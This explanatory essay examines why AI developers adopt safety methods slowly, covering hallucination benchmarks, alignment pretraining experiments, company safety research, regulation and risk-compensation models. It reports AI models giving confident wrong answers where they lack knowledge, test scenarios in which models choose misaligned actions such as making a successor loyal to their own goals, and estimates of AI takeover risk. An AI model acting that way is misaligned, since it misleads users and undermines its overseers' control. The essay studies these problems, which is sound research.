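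The developer could publish its own results with a penalty for errors, but buyers might suspect it of choosing the scoring that flattered it, and they could not compare its results with those of rivals. The people who run a benchmark also have a reason to keep the scoring as it is, because new rules make it hard to compare new results with old ones. This resembles the excess inertia on the railways, except that the developers need a third party, the people who run the benchmark, to make the change.

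Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide might still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They therefore do not expect another hallucination test to help much while the main tests reward guessing. They want the main tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, as some national exams do. A model that knows the penalty can guess when it is zero and hold back when it is high, but if the penalty is secret, only a model that is always right can suit every possible penalty.

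Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a safety technique in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). With this technique, a model answers a question twice and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines to answer. Four leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The technique reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy because some discarded answers were right. Kalai and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a barrier to adoption. The extra computation is another barrier, since generating two answers and checking them has an alignment tax of more than 100% by Leike's measure.

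Whether abstaining is better than guessing in every respect depends on the user. A student who plans to look up the answer anyway may welcome a guess, but an engineer asking how much weight a lift can carry would not. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer lets one model serve both users.

### Changes in benchmarks and models

Some newer tests do penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examines products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 4 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers did not tell the products about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold. Researchers are also studying how to encourage abstention, as in *I-CALM* (2026).

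The older tests have changed less. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four of the best known (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still gave no credit for declining to answer. All four date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what developers now aim for.

Better scoring has not reliably produced more cautious models either. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reports hallucinations alongside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy there in April 2026, at 57%. But when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, or roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 refusals per 100 questions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score 19. A model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals would score 30, despite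 its lower accuracy. OpenAI knew about the problem, because its researchers had published their argument for penalties seven months before GPT-5.5 came out.

A model that often declines to answer may not decline at the right times. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on how open models respond to stated scoring rules, makes this distinction in its title. A model that declines 30% of questions whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9 has learned to be cautious, but it is not using the penalty to decide when to answer.

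### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

Process supervision and penalties for guessing shape a model after it has learned to predict text, whereas alignment pretraining changes the text it learns from. The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie to people or seize power. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and then behave that way itself when told it is an AI assistant.

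In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They generated millions of documents, including mock news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. About 1% of a model's training text came from one of these sets.

They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

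| Training text | Questions like those in the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked on questions the documents had not covered. The effect persisted after the models were further trained as assistants. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with added good examples did so 9% of the time.

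After the assistant training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model, which fits the theory poorly. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, adding good examples may not be the only way to get some of the benefit.

The model trained on good examples throughout averaged 45% on seven standard tests of ability, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Its score was 74% rather than 85% on easy science questions, and 55% rather than 66% on a test of physical common sense. When the researchers added these examples only near the end of training, the average was 47%. They had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so part of the difference may be chance. On these figures, alignment pretraining slightly reduces ability, so it does not improve both safety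 and performance. Tice and colleagues describe the loss as minimal and hope that a better mixture of text will remove it.

The safety result also needs testing on larger models. Choosing between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, but the model may act differently when it has real tools and a long task. The researchers did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning that leading developers now use, and that training might weaken the effect. They also found that alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

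It is too early to say that this method has stalled. The study appeared in January 2026, and the industrial firms Mansfield studied often took far longer to adopt a profitable technique. A developer could also have adopted it without outsiders noticing, since adding 1% more training text doesn't obviously change the product.

### Which of the older explanations fit

Weak results at scale best explain why process supervision stalled. As with surgical checklists, the first result was good, but the gain seems to have shrunk in a different setting. A process reward model was useful for choosing among finished answers, but DeepSeek found it much less useful for training the model that writes them. If DeepSeek is right, it did not turn down a method that would have improved both safety and performance.

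The cost of changing the training process also counted against process supervision, but it poorly explains why the other two methods stalled. Developers train new models so often that they can add a method to the next one without scrapping anything early, whereas a railway wagon lasts for decades. Alignment pretraining is especially easy to add. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by continuing a model's training on another billion tokens (word fragments), half of them from the new documents. A full run on 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip, so at that rate another billion would take about 36 hours. Writing the documents and testing the result would cost more than the extra training.

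A developer carries its code, data, staff expertise and success measures from one model to the next. Shared benchmarks are therefore a kind of installed base, and they hold back both alignment pretraining and abstention. The usual tests would detect the 2 to 4 points lost with alignment pretraining, but not the fall in misaligned answers from 34% to 9%.

Customers cannot see the benefit of alignment pretraining, or tell whether a developer rewarded a model's reasoning steps or only its final answers. They can see a model decline a question, but that looks like a failure, and worse than a confident wrong answer that nobody has checked yet.

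### What companies research and publish

If developers favour safety methods that also make their products more useful, their research should lean the same way. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged how far each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Six of their eleven categories were:

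| Research area | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | large, and often quick |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 | indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | allows riskier uses, but can lower peak performance |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 9 | some ideas for making models more capable |
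| Honest AI | 3 | large |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | little, except by allowing wider use |

Human feedback and the lack of papers on control fit the pattern, but honest AI does not. Delaney and colleagues thought that fewer false statements would make models much more useful and open new markets, yet only 4% of the papers were about honesty. They expected companies to do more of this research if the technical results were promising. Work by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI is consistent with that forecast.

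The number may be low for several reasons. Some of the research was very theoretical, so companies may have doubted that it would be useful soon. The benchmarks may also have discouraged the work, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Or companies may have done the research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety method that makes a model more capable is commercially valuable, so publishing it would help competitors. Suppose companies ran 30 projects on honesty and published a tenth of them, and ran 6 on a topic with no commercial value and published half. Each topic would have three papers, even though companies had run five times as many projects on honesty.

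Companies have the most reason to hide their use of the methods most likely to improve both safety and performance. Anyone can count roundabouts, and an observer in an operating room can see whether the team uses a surgical checklist. Outsiders can also measure abstention by asking a model questions, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* did. But they cannot tell from a model's answers whether it was trained with process supervision or alignment pretraining, because a model that reasons well or gives few misaligned answers might have learned to do so by some other method.

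DeepSeek's account of its unsuccessful attempts is unusual because it gives a developer's reasons for rejecting a method, but it covers only one company and one model. Other developers may also have rejected process supervision, or they may have got it to work and seen no advantage in telling their competitors.

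## What could raise adoption in AI, and whether safety would follow

The safety methods a developer adopts depend partly on whom it is trying to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety group, contrasts two ways a developer might choose.

A developer that trades safety against usefulness efficiently picks the measures that remove the most risk per unit of usefulness lost. It may share safety researchers' worries but have a rival close behind. Or it may worry less, but accept safety measures, up to some total loss of usefulness, to satisfy well-informed employees who might otherwise quit. In both cases, when researchers reduce how much usefulness a method sacrifices, the developer gets more safety for the same total loss.

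A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff favours safety measures they can see and check. Suppose a developer will give up 8 units of usefulness for such measures. Monitoring its AI agents would reduce usefulness by 3 units and the risk of a disaster by 6 percentage points, and a change in training would reduce them by 5 and 4. A set of published tests would use up all 8 units and reduce the risk by 1 point, but only the tests would impress the regulator. A developer trying to reduce risk as much as possible would choose monitoring and the training change, which together remove 10 points of risk, while one trying to satisfy the regulator would choose the tests and remove 1.

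A regulator could in principle restore efficiency by capping the total risk and letting developers choose how to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year, which he thinks would seem insane to regulators. If a company reports a risk below some official threshold, he will probably think its assessment is wrong.

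Shlegeris offers no data for his account of outside pressure, but it fits Ontario's hospitals, which reported near-perfect use of surgical checklists. Adoption of a dominant improvement depends less on the developer's motives, because any developer wants better performance if the gain justifies switching. Shlegeris's distinction matters more when the performance gain is small or uncertain, as it was for process supervision and alignment pretraining.

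### Ready-made code and better scoring

Ready-to-use code makes a new method easier to try and adopt than a paper does. Shlegeris notes that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers. TRL, a free training library from the company Hugging Face, already lets programmers run direct preference optimisation, or train a process reward model, without writing the algorithm themselves.

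But somebody has to pay for such code. If a method is worth 5 to each of ten developers but costs each of them 8 to build, none will adopt it. Shared code that costs 12 to write and cuts each developer's own cost to 2 would leave the ten better off by 18 in total. But a developer that paid for the code alone would lose 9, so a charity, a government or a group of companies would probably have to fund it.

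Code also cannot show that a method is worth using. DeepSeek objected that the gain from process rewards did not justify the extra computing, and a convenient library does not resolve that objection. Developers would need results from a large model, including its performance, and few outside researchers can afford to produce them.

Changing benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, as some newer ones already do, would help developers that fear a cautious model will rank lower. Developers would still have little reason to improve anything the tests don't measure, and they could train a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer elsewhere.

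### Large buyers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares complex AI systems to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot judge directly. A government or large bank can reduce this problem by running its own tests and writing the results it requires into the contract.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order's definition of truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, so it should favour models that can do this. But the budget office's guidance that December relied largely on documents from the seller, such as usage policies and model cards, which describe a model and its testing. An agency that checks only these documents could buy a model that has adopted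 the improvement in name only.

A buyer also needs to offer enough business to justify the developer's costs. If a change in training costs the developer 10 and one agency's contract would bring in a profit of 4, the developer will turn down the contract. Three such agencies with the same requirement could make the change worthwhile. Even then, buyers mainly protect themselves. A hospital might pay more for a model that invents fewer drug doses, but it has little reason to pay for a lower risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

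### Disclosure duties

Disclosure laws could help outsiders learn which safety methods a developer has used or rejected. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their training and testing since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation has to cover training methods, so regulators, though not the public, could find out whether a developer used alignment pretraining.

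California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own published rules, which should discourage adoption in name only. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

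Neither law requires developers to explain publicly why they didn't adopt a promising method. A developer can also write its framework to fit what it already does. Outsiders may therefore learn how it tests for disasters without learning which improvements it could have made.

In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, also voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

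### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can raise s, the share of the harm the developer bears. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

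If the states win, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent harms like these, which a court may be able to trace to particular conversations. But developers may still choose safeguards that are easy to show a jury, such as age checks and warning messages, over changes in training that are hard to explain.

Liability gives much weaker protection against a disaster that causes more harm than the company could pay for. A 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company with $500 billion in assets could pay at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. Even if every victim could sue and win, the company would bear only 5% of the expected loss (s = 0.05).

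### When safety becomes cheaper

Wider adoption would not necessarily make the world safer, because developers can respond to a safer method by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models how this could happen among competing developers.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a version with explicit equations. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, x, and performance, y. In a simple case, its performance p and its odds o of avoiding a disaster are

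p = b × y

o = a × x / p^θ

Odds of 4 mean a 4-in-5 chance of avoiding a disaster. The numbers a and b measure how much safety and performance a unit of computing produces. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If either causes a disaster, neither gets the prize and each loses d. With N for the chance that neither causes a disaster and r for the price of computing, the first developer's expected payoff is

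N × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) − (1 − N) × d − r × (x₁ + y₁)

Take a = 6, b = 1, θ = 1, d = 0 and r = 0.0096. Neither developer can then gain by changing its spending alone when o × (o − 1) = 2a/b. That gives odds of 4, since 4 × 3 = 12. Now suppose a new method doubles a, so that the same computing buys twice as much safety:

| | Chance that neither causes a disaster | Performance of each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 64% | 10 |
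| New method, same spending | 79% | 10 |
| New method, after both developers adjust | 71% | 12.8 |
| Method that doubles both a and b, after both adjust | 64% | 20 |

When safety becomes cheaper, the developers spend 13% less on it and more on performance, which cancels about half of the possible gain in safety. *Safety and performance with competing managers* describes the same pattern, in which cheaper safety raises both safety and performance.

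The last row is closer to a dominant improvement, since the same amount of computing now yields more safety and more performance. Both developers would want this method, and neither would have a reason to change its spending, so each would get twice the performance with the same odds of avoiding a disaster. The race would become safer if θ were below 1 and more dangerous if it were above 1. The effect of a dominant improvement therefore depends heavily on how much harder it is to make a more capable AI system safe, which has to be estimated outside the model.

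### When total risk rises or falls

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that models races between states, finds that when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can reduce the benefit of making those technologies safer, or even make a disaster more likely.

A simple case shows how a reversal can happen. Two developers each choose between a cautious model with a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful one with a 50% risk. The winner deploys its model. A powerful model beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and two models of the same type are equally likely to win. Winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster is worth -100 to each developer. Each developer does best by choosing the cautious model, whatever the other chooses.

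Then researchers cut the powerful model's risk to 10%. If its rival chooses the cautious model, a developer now expects 63.6 from the powerful model and 47 from the cautious one. If its rival chooses the powerful model, it expects 35 and 11.2. Both developers therefore choose the powerful model, so the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%, and each expects 35 instead of the earlier 47. If researchers could cut the powerful model's risk to 1%, the total risk would fall to 1%.

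The reversal is sharp because there are only two models to choose from. In the earlier example, developers could adjust their spending gradually and lost only part of the safety gain. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk possible in the SPT model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions.

The direct benefit is offset least when developers are already building the most powerful models they can. If both developers had ignored the harm from a disaster and chosen the powerful model from the start, cutting its risk from 50% to 10% would have lowered the total risk by the full 40 percentage points. A safety method may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, provided they adopt it. Some of this benefit would be lost if the method also allowed still more powerful models,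 though Modeling Cooperation expects developers to offset less of it than when they are holding back.

A cap on risk could also turn a safety gain into a performance gain. If a regulator allows a 5% risk and a developer wants as much performance as possible, the developer will run a 5% risk with or without the safer method. The developer has a strong reason to adopt the method because it allows more performance at the same risk, but total risk falls only if the regulator then lowers the cap.

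The result may also depend on who gets the method. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer's computing is cheap enough, the race can become very safe, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller advantage can make the race more dangerous. Shlegeris thinks a concerned developer with more capability would spend more on safety, but he notes that capability advances spread between companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market.

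Slowing the race may also reduce risk more than adding safety work. Gan models three companies developing AI that can surpass human scientists, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing would lower that chance to 53.6%. A common rule on how much computing goes into capability research would lower it to 4.1%, by stretching the period from 18 months to 69. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan's conclusion about the White House accord does not depend on the exact figures, since audits can reduce risk without reducing what each company gains by going faster.

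### Antilock brakes and seat belts

Road safety offers some evidence of risk compensation. Antilock brakes (ABS) stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. The cars with ABS crashed about as often as the others, or slightly more. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways the drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

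Random assignment makes it unlikely that worse drivers got the better brakes. But taxi drivers can earn more by driving faster, so they may compensate for better brakes more than other people do. The brakes may also prevent few crashes in ordinary traffic, even if nobody drives differently. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that ABS clearly improved braking on test tracks but had a less certain effect on crashes. Later research found that ABS reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but increased run-off-road crashes by 35%.

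Drivers compensate less for seat belts. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths because drivers had become less careful. Crandall and Graham later found some compensation, but too little to cancel the benefit, according to a research review by the Flemish road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006). Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's 1983 seat-belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They warned that other causes might explain the increases. Most estimates of compensation on the roads are less than half of the direct benefit.

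Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid also lists four conditions, proposed by James Hedlund in 2000, under which people tend to compensate for a safety measure: they notice it, it affects them, they have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they are free to do so. All four seem to apply to AI developers at least as strongly as to drivers. A developer knows which method it has adopted, can measure the effect, profits from a more capable model, and has few legal limits on what it may build. The road-safety estimate of less than half may therefore be too optimistic for AI.

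The same review reports that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries, perhaps because drivers can feel improved brakes but not an airbag. By analogy, developers may compensate more for training that improves a model's everyday behavior than for emergency limits on the damage it could do. The analogy fails if developers see those limits as permission to deploy riskier models.

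### What would count against the model

The prediction that developers will respond to a safety gain by taking more risk for performance depends on several assumptions. Developers must know roughly how much risk the method removes, and have a more powerful option that they had avoided because of this risk. They must also gain by outperforming rivals and lose something in a disaster, even if only that gain. But competition can also lead a company to delay deployment so that it can learn from its rivals' trials, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*.

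In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition and not with the level of risk. If companies behave the same way, making AI systems safer will not by itself make developers more reckless, though a method that leaves one developer behind the others might. A simplified race is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake, but the result casts doubt on the importance of risk, which is central to the model.

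A company could test the idea on its own AI agents by giving some randomly chosen teams a better monitoring system a few months before the others. It could then compare the permissions each team gives its agents, the number of tasks the agents run and the harm they cause. Counting only harm per task could hide compensation. If agents cause harm in 1% of 1,000 tasks, they cause 10 incidents. If better monitoring halves the rate but the team then runs 4,000 tasks, the total doubles to 20, though the extra work may be worth it.

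If teams with the new monitor gave their agents no more freedom or work and had fewer incidents, the prediction would be wrong for that method inside that company. To test the effect of competition between companies, researchers could check separately whether, after a safety method spreads, developers that use it release models sooner, shorten their testing or give agents wider access than similar developers without it. But outsiders can make this comparison only if they know which developers adopted the method and when, and most developers do not disclose this.
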